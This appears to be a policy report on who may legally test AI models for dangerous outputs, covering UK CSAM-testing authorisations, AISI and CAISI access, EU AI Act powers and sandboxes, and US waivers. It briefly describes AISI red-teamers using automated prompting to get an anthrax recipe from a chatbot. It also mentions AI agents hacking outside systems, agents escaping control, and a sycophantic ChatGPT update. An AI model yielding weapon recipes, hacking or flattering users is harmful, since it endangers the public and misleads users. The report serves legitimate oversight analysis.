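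According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. According to the memorandum, officials in the Home Office or another department could also be testers. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks, protect sensitive data and look after the testers. Testers need this support because someone has to look at the results, at least until software can grade them reliably.

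### Should testing be compulsory?

Child-protection charities' main complaint is that the scheme is voluntary. When the government announced it, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but told the BBC that it "cannot be optional". She wanted the law to require AI developers to use it.

The Internet Watch Foundation also welcomed the power, but pointed out in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". It wants an AI Bill that would require developers to show before release that no one can adapt their systems to generate CSAM. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Growing up in the online world* (May 2026), a group of child-protection organisations called for "legal requirements for robust product testing" of chatbots and penalties for companies that fail to manage the risks.

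The case for a duty is that a voluntary scheme may attract the companies whose models least need testing. A large developer with a reputation to protect has some reason to apply. A small company that advertises an "uncensored" image generator has almost none, since a test would cost money, especially if the government charges fees, and would produce written evidence that its product makes illegal images.

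The charities also cite public opinion. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* reports that 78% of 2,204 British adults surveyed by the polling company Savanta thought AI companies should be made to test for harms before release. The question was about AI-related harms in general, so respondents who supported compulsory testing may not have considered that it could involve making abuse images.

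Ministers may be able to solve part of the problem without imposing a duty. Section 111 does not limit authorisation to the company that made the technology, or require that company's agreement. A minister could authorise the Internet Watch Foundation to test any chatbot the public can use, including those whose owners would never apply. This would have let the analysts test the chatbots they found in May. It would not help before release, when only the developer has the model, and the charity would still have to comply with computer-misuse law.

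A duty would also create difficulties. The charities want proof that a model *cannot* be adapted for abuse, and no number of failed attempts can prove that. For a model that anyone can download, the obvious test is to retrain it on sexual material and see what it generates, which means building the kind of generator that section 72 will outlaw. A workable duty would probably have to specify a standard set of tests. It would also have to come after the regulations, since Parliament can hardly order companies to do something that is still a crime.

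Ministers have replied only in general terms. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He was answering questions about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers, and he made no commitment on CSAM.

According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, the government also announced in February 2026 that it would make AI chatbot providers protect users from illegal content under the Online Safety Act, which until then covered mainly social media, search engines and pornography sites. That duty would give providers a strong reason to test even if no law required testing. But the government only gave itself the power to make such rules later. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns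 on children's safety online, complained in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament that the power was very broad, had little substance and did not define a chatbot.

If ministers use that power before they make the testing regulations, chatbot companies will be responsible for keeping CSAM out of their products' answers but will risk prosecution if they test for it directly.

The authorities also can't rely on catching the images afterwards. In November 2026 Ofcom announced rules that would require some services to use *hash-matching*, which compares each uploaded file with a database of known illegal images. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the measures should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves. A newly generated image won't be in the database. Ofcom also expects some platforms to use software that detects unknown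 material, but that too works only after the image exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025. Those figures don't show how many came from models that authorised testing could have fixed. Many offenders adapt downloadable models on their own computers, where a developer's later fixes won't reach them.

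### The United States

American law has no equivalent of section 111, and the federal defence for people with fewer than three images is too narrow to cover automated testing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, has argued for a narrow federal safe harbour for this kind of testing.

A safe harbour would be quicker than the British scheme, and it would not depend on whether the government of the day liked the company. But Congress would have to stop offenders from claiming to be testers. It could limit the protection to developers testing their own models, or require testers to notify the authorities before they start, though the second option would make the safe harbour similar to the British scheme.

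Arkansas has an exception for testing in its law, but it gives testers little protection by itself because a state can excuse people only from state crimes. A federal prosecutor could still charge a tester whose work was lawful under Arkansas law. Prosecutors might well choose not to, but a company that went ahead would be relying on their restraint. Only Congress can remove the federal risk, and even then a company with staff or servers in several states would have to check each state's law.

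OpenAI's policy blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, includes measures that companies can take without handling illegal images. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, it recommends that AI systems detect risky prompts and patterns of behaviour, refuse prohibited requests and interrupt attempts at exploitation. These measures are sensible, but a developer still needs to know how often they fail.

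A developer can lawfully find out part of the answer by testing whether its model will produce adult pornography and, separately, whether it will draw children in ordinary scenes. If the model does both, it can probably combine them, and the developer can remove one ability or the other. This weakens the case for permission, at least for models that have no need to produce sexual images of any kind. The method cannot show whether a filter would catch the combined request, or whether a determined offender could word it so that the filter missed it, but direct testing could.

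British permission will not remove the legal risk in America either. If a British charity prompts a chatbot that runs on a server in Virginia, the image is created in Virginia. A minister in London can give the charity a defence in a British court, but American prosecutors could still pursue the company that owns the server. Many of the leading models belong to American companies. The safest arrangement would probably be to run a copy of the model on computers in Britain, with the developer's agreement.

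### Could the same design cover hacking or weapons?

A CSAM test involves an act that would be a crime without the defence. The harm is serious, especially if the image shows a real child, but the tester can limit the harm by keeping the image on a closed system and deleting it.

Hacking tests are different, because the tester commits a crime only if the attack reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. A defence modelled on section 111 would therefore be unnecessary if the attack stayed on computers whose owners had agreed, and would excuse the tester if it spread to others.

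A defence under section 111 might not help the tester much. The British hacking offence requires knowledge, so a tester whose AI agent escapes unnoticed may not be guilty anyway. She is more likely to face a compensation claim from the business whose systems the agent damaged. Section 111 provides defences to crimes and doesn't protect her against civil claims. It shouldn't protect her against this one, because the business never agreed to take part.

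The British government plans to handle AI hacking differently. In October 2026 Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Officials would also develop ways to contain AI agents that got out of control. These measures suit AI hacking better than a legal defence would, because the danger is losing control of a test that began lawfully.

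Weapons tests look more like CSAM tests in law, because possessing the model's answer can itself be a crime under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. A minister might try to give testers firmer protection than the defence of reasonable excuse by adding section 58 to the list in section 112. The wording of section 112 does not obviously prevent this. But the heading of section 111 refers to "Obscenity etc offences", and the Home Office justified the power to add to the list as a way to keep up with the law on prohibited images. A court might well decide that Parliament had not agreed to anything so different, so a new Act would be safer.

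Even with a new Act, the British design would need changing. A tester can delete an abuse image but may remember a workable method for making a pathogen. A leak could kill people outside the test, and a fine would be far too light a penalty for causing it. Naming the tester in advance would still be useful, because the minister could check her background and laboratory. But few private companies or charities would pass a serious check for tests this dangerous, and the minister might do better to give the work to a government laboratory.

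## Leaving the most dangerous tests to public institutes and accredited auditors

Some people would go further than vetting private testers. They would let students, charities and companies look for ordinary faults, but keep the most dangerous tests, such as measuring how much a model can help someone build a weapon, for government laboratories and government-accredited auditors. They argue that the state can hold the secret information these tests need, and that it doesn't sell the models being tested. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister set up AISI, the British government's testing institute, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

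### A test that outsiders could not lawfully run

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic put a copy of Claude on a top-secret computer system, where government staff with security clearances could question it and compare its answers with what they knew about real weapons.

An outsider would not have had the clearance to do this or the secret information needed to check Claude's answers. Anthropic's engineers, who had built the model, didn't have either.

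The work also produced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's 2025 account, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the agency wrote a list of warning signs in a form that the company's engineers could lawfully read. The engineers used the list to build the filter without having to see the secrets that the filter protects. On a few hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

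The test was small and used made-up conversations, and the company reported the result itself. Nobody outside the arrangement can check the list or learn what Claude told the agency, so the public has to trust two bodies that both have reasons to call the project a success.

The argument from secrecy is weaker for biology and hacking than for nuclear weapons. Governments hold nearly all the detailed knowledge of those weapons, but much of the knowledge needed to misuse biology is in published papers and university laboratories, and many of the best hackers work for private firms. The case for having the state run biological and hacking tests depends more on what happens to the results. The New York Times watched four AISI staff try to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until it gave them a list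 of equipment and a recipe. A government would understandably want very few people to have that transcript.

### How AISI and CAISI get their models

AISI has £360 million in government funding and about 100 employees, who come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It works on the risks of hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's opinions. It has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports these gaps to the company that made the model, and the company tries to fix them.

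Under voluntary agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give AISI access to new models before their public release, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

These agreements have no legal power behind them, so AISI can't order a company to provide a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its researchers also don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. A company that refuses to cooperate risks annoying the government and loses the chance to tell customers that AISI has tested its product. Refusing may also make legislation more likely, since Narayan has not ruled out binding rules.

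CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

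The White House framework for testing frontier models before release, in which CAISI has a role, is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. A House committee approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but the centre would still need a separate power to demand models.

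AP compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The agency can buy the cars it tests from a dealer, an advantage neither AI institute has, because unreleased models with their safeguards off are not for sale.

The developer's agreement also gives the institutes most of the legal protection they need, but it does not cover illegal content. Working for the government is not a defence to possessing an indecent image of a child. The first version of Britain's testing clause covered tests by the Secretary of State, which suggests that ministers thought even their own officials needed a defence. AISI's staff would need an authorisation under section 111 before they tested for CSAM. When they obtain a recipe for anthrax, they presumably rely on the Terrorism Act's defence of reasonable excuse, as a private tester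 would, although a court would accept it from them much more readily.

### The European Commission's power to demand a model

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU can legally require providers to test their models. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods and adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

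Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce these duties and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92, it can do so in two situations:

- the information the provider has supplied is not enough to show whether it is complying
- the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts

The European Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can ask for source code and for access to the model through the provider's normal interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

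These powers are strongest for a model that is already on sale in Europe. Even if the Commission compelled Anthropic to hand over Claude, it could still be unable to run the NNSA's test because it has no nuclear weapons laboratory.

Like Article 55, Article 92 does not excuse an offence committed during a test. It gives the Commission a right to access the model, which defeats any complaint from the provider about hacking or breach of terms, but it has no rule about unlawful output. The Commission's officials are probably safe, because a protocol to the EU treaties gives them immunity from legal proceedings for their official acts. The protocol does not cover the provider's engineers, and it may not cover an independent expert working for the Commission, since it applies to officials and other servants of the Union.

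A national parliament could fill the gap for CSAM. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires countries to punish making or possessing the material only when someone does it "without right", and its preamble says this allows defences for scientific and similar purposes. But each country would have to write its own defence, and a company testing in Dublin and Paris would need a defence in both Irish and French law.

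### Accredited private auditors

A government that can't hire enough testers could accredit private ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check on whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor would need secure access to information the developer doesn't publish.

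Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time, while at the highest, auditors check the company continuously, using methods that would still work if the company were trying to deceive them. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They accept that the higher levels depend on unfinished technical work and that there are too few auditors.

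Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, argued in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because the reasons for their behavior are harder to understand. That is a good reason to want a skilled auditor, but it also means a poor one could easily miss something important.

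American states have tried several ways of giving private auditors an official role. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have had a defence if sued for injury or damage. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and people injured by the systems would have borne the consequences of any leniency.

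The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let the public report misconduct. Enrolment identifies an auditor to customers but does not show that the auditor can find a dangerous flaw in a frontier model. Illinois's SB 315 also uses outside audits to check frontier developers.

Accreditation under these measures means that someone has been judged competent and honest, but it does not permit them to do anything illegal. A state could add such a permission, but the federal offences would still apply, as they do under Arkansas's exception for testing. An accredited auditor could therefore inspect a company's records of a CSAM test, but could commit a crime by repeating the test or even opening the folder of results.

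Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow closer scrutiny than an occasional audit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

An evaluator who works inside the company could see things that AISI does not, including how the company trains a model and how its staff use it before release. She could also watch a dangerous test while it was running, which might be the only useful time to object. But the promise gives her no legal right to stay if the company wants her to leave. Over a year or two, she might also come to see the company's problems as its engineers do.

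Later that month, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump, also voluntary, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

### Who the testers depend on

An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. A public institute doesn't have that problem, and AISI has also taken some care over conflicts of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He gave up a great deal of money by selling, since Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading for $900 billion when The New York Times interviewed him.

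Apart from senior leaders, his staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which implies that it is temporary. A tester who expects to apply to OpenAI in two years may be reluctant to delay its latest release.

AISI as an organisation also needs the companies' goodwill. If it published an embarrassing report without warning, the company could withhold its next model, and AISI could do nothing about it. AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Withholding dangerous details, such as a recipe for anthrax, is justified, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether AISI has ever softened a finding to keep its access.

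CAISI's difficulty is with politicians. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. An official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, AP reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

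Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both may be right. But CAISI had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. If CAISI published them, readers could at least look for signs of interference.

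The state doesn't sell the product, but it can still have conflicts of interest. A government may want its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or want to keep a newly discovered hacking technique for its own spies. AISI works closely with Britain's security agencies, which helps it understand serious attacks but could also give it a reason to keep quiet about one.

Neither institute has much capacity to spare. A red team at AISI needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT, and the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. AISI can work quickly, but a hundred people cannot give the same attention to every version of every model. If the law barred everyone else from running the most dangerous tests, some models would be tested late or not at all. Accredited auditors could do some of the testing,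 but they would recruit from the same small group of experts.

### The dispute over British access

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing. By September it had no access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month to submit a model.

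Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

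The explanation has some merit, because if a new model can break into government networks, Washington has good reason to secure its own before more people get access, even in a friendly government. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the stated policy only if the Americans had tested it first. Under the policy, Washington would also have chosen when AISI could test each model, and the tests might have come too late to change anything before release.

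As far as anyone has reported, it was only a request, but the companies had reason to take it seriously. Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg.

British officials played down the effect. The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that AISI take a leading role in global AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

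On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had reversed the request and that American companies could again give AISI early access. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeated the report but had no immediate response from the president's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the original request, which a British official had confirmed.

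The dispute lasted only a few weeks in public, but it exposed a weakness that more money for AISI would not fix. Britain can authorise its own experts to run any test it likes, but most models worth testing belong to American companies, and another government can ask those companies not to send them. A British law requiring access before release would help, because companies would have something to lose by refusing. It would help less if Washington forbade the export, because a company would probably keep its model out of Britain rather than defy its own government. The Commission could face the same difficulty in Europe.

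### What Washington has done since October

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That period ends in February 2027. The task force agreed to commission a report on infrastructure risks, biology, and the control of models. The White House said members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

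So far Clayton has concentrated on accidents. He wants companies to report them promptly, and the task force is considering making this compulsory. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, and said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is tougher than the administration's earlier position, but it deals with tests that have gone wrong and doesn't settle who should run them.

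The Justice Department announced a separate task force in November, whose jobs include writing guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That guidance could tell testers when prosecutors would not charge them, as the department's 2022 policy did for security researchers. But the memorandum that set up the task force mainly concerns misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

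Congress has considered stronger measures. In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

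By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor that no committee would act before the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The Democrats then won both houses. Cruz said afterwards that he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risks in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

Two other proposals are more definite about outside testers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress.

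| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Who could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Disputed | The government, which the company could challenge in court | No agreement |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and independent auditors | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
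| Anthropic's draft | Developers, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

Under Anthropic's version, the Commerce Department could stop a model only if it showed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it. The draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could replace state audit schemes with a single federal one that a developer had helped to design.

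The FRONTIER Act may change a lot before a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat rewriting the bill, may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and would override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and AP found in December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

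Some of the other bills could make testing harder. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a government-led process for testing and verifying models, and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. AISI's algorithm for wearing down a chatbot's safeguards seems to be that kind of software, and outside researchers use similar tools. Ro Khanna, a Democrat in the House, plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards, but testing a model without safeguards starts with an employee disabling them. Both bills would need an exception for testers, and Congress would have to decide who qualified.

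## Permitting supervised deployments through sandboxes and waivers

The tests discussed so far mostly take place before release, on computers the tester controls. Some people think regulators should also permit limited releases to real users, because some faults appear only in real use. A model that sorts patients by urgency might do well on old hospital records and then cause harm because busy nurses stop checking its answers. A red team working from the same records would miss this, since the fault lies partly in how the nurses use the model.

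OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. By OpenAI's own account, the update had done well in tests and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it even though some expert testers thought the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off. A small release isn't enough by itself. Somebody also has to measure the right thing, and it helps if that person can stop the release without worrying about the launch date.

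The benefit of a small release also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. A release to 100 million people would harm about 10,000 of them if nobody caught the fault. A trial with 30,000 people would harm about three, and would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case that the company could notice. With 600 people, that chance falls to about 6%.

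This calculation assumes that the harm falls on users. An AI agent working for a single user can break into other companies' computers, so limiting the number of users protects outsiders much less.

### When the EU requires permission

The EU's AI Act requires no permission for most testing before release. Article 2(8) (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024) excludes research, testing and development done before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service, although other EU law still applies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation.

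A developer can therefore attack its own recruitment tool on a closed network without applying to anyone under the Act. To try the tool on real job applicants before putting it on the market, the developer must meet the conditions of either Article 57, on sandboxes, or Article 60, on real-world tests outside them. A trial that meets these conditions doesn't count as putting the tool on the market, so the developer can run it before completing the checks that the Act requires for a sale.

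An *AI regulatory sandbox* is a scheme in which a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system for a limited time. The authority and the company agree on a plan covering the objectives, methods, timetable and conditions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* allows any provider that meets the published criteria to take part, and requires the authority to decide on an application within three months. Small companies normally pay nothing. The trial can last as long as its size and complexity justify, and the authority can extend it.

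The European Commission has since adopted binding common rules for these schemes. Applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market, or that it has changed enough to need a new assessment, according to *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report from newmoney.

Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, protects a company from administrative fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on it. For example, a data protection authority that advised on how a hospital trial used patients' records could not fine the company for following that advice.

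This protection is narrow. Most of the Act's duties begin when a system goes on the market or into service, so a company testing beforehand may have few fines under the Act to avoid. Article 57 also protects only against administrative fines. It doesn't prevent criminal prosecution, and the company remains liable for any damage the trial does to third parties. For example, a patient having a heart attack can still sue if the hospital model sends them to the back of the queue.

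The authority can suspend or end the trial if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce. After the trial, it writes an exit report, which the company can use to show that its product complies with the Act. Other regulators must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their own assessments to a reasonable extent.

### Testing outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) summarises the original conditions in Articles 60 and 61. The main ones are:

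- **Approval:** the company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires otherwise.
- **Duration:** the test can last no longer than it needs to, up to six months, with a possible extension of another six.
- **Consent:** participants must agree freely after learning what the test involves and what inconvenience it may cause. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and ask the company to delete their personal data.
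- **Reversibility:** people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The company must also register most tests in a non-public part of an EU database, put qualified people in charge, and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must report serious incidents and fix the cause, or suspend the test until it does. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. As in a sandbox, the company is liable for any damage.

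*Recital 141*, part of the lawmakers' reasons for the scheme as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets law enforcement test without consent where asking for it would make the test impossible. A police force testing a system for spotting suspects, for example, could not realistically ask them first, even though they have the most to lose if the system is wrong.

The 30-day rule is a more general weakness because it lets an understaffed authority approve a plan without reading it. Approval is supposed to mean that an official has thought about the people in the test. Inspectors could still stop a bad test later, but by then someone may have lost a job or a university place because of it.

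The reversibility condition protects people more, because it rules out some tests however useful they might be. A recruitment tool can meet the condition because a company can disregard its ranking and ask a person to read the applications again, but the condition excludes tests that could lead to a stolen file or a published recipe for a toxin, since neither can be undone.

### What changed in 2026

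The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, gives every member state until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than the original Act allowed. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it also postponed the start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A country that uses all the extra time will open its sandbox four months before those duties begin. The authority can take three months to decide on an application, so a company that applies on the opening day might have one month to test its product before the duties start.

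The Omnibus also allows real-world tests of more products. Article 60 now covers high-risk AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to permit tests of AI in another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. For these tests, the company and the authority must agree on a testing plan.

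Another change, which matters more for frontier developers, now allows the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, to set up its own sandbox. It would cover most AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the general-purpose model inside them, such as ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. But the AI Office does not have to create this sandbox, and if it does, it must give priority to small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to qualify for priority.

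None of this permits a practice that the Act bans. The Omnibus added a ban on selling or using certain systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of people who haven't consented. Its preamble says the CSAM ban should not prevent red teaming to check that a system complies, where national law provides a defence. This helps testers because it recognises their work as a legitimate reason for generating the material. But an agreed sandbox plan would not protect a company in a country whose criminal law had no such defence.

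### American waivers

American schemes are more direct because a company asks the government to suspend particular rules that hinder it. Texas and Utah already have such programmes. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal one, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025.

| Scheme | What it can relax | Who decides | Maximum length | What it leaves in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal agencies' regulations | The agency responsible for the rule, with an appeal to the White House science office | Two years at a time, ten in total | State law, and crimes defined in Acts of Congress |
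| Texas | State licensing requirements and other state rules named in the approval | The Department of Information Resources, with the agencies concerned | 36 months, or longer for good cause | The prohibitions in the state's AI law, and federal law |
| Utah | Penalties and other terms of state regulation, as set out in an agreement | The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, with the agencies concerned | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 | Federal law, and any state rule the agreement doesn't mention |

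Under Cruz's bill, an applicant would have to explain how it would limit risks to health and safety, financial harm to consumers, and unfair or deceptive practices. If an agency didn't answer in time, the White House would presume it had no objection. The science office could also overrule an agency that said no, so an official whose job was to promote American technology could override one with expertise in, for example, medical devices.

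Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse in January when the current Congress ends, and Cruz would then have to persuade a Congress controlled by Democrats to pass it.

The Texas programme began in January 2026 under the state's new AI law. Participants can test a system without a licence they would otherwise need, and the attorney general can't take action against them for breaking a rule that the state has waived. Participants must report every quarter on the system's performance, their efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from users. The state can't waive the AI law's own prohibitions, which include bans on developing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material, or with the intent of encouraging people to harm themselves.

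Utah negotiates each agreement separately. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class without their review.

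The Doctronic trial comes close to what supporters of supervised deployment have in mind. The AI does something the law normally reserves for a professional, the state has excluded some of the most dangerous drugs, and the company must get through a period of close checking before it has more freedom. But 250 renewals is a small sample. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the doctors would have about a 78% chance of seeing no such mistake in a given class.

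### What the trials have shown

There is little evidence yet that AI sandboxes make products safer. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), reports that Spain was the only EU country with one in operation in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and by December 2025 the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines for other companies.

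Guidelines are useful, but they don't show how many faults the trial found, or whether the companies would have found them anyway. Utah's AI office studied mental-health chatbots before the state passed a law in 2025 that requires them to tell users they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data. The study seems to have helped legislators write a better law, but it also doesn't show whether supervised chatbots harmed fewer people than unsupervised ones.

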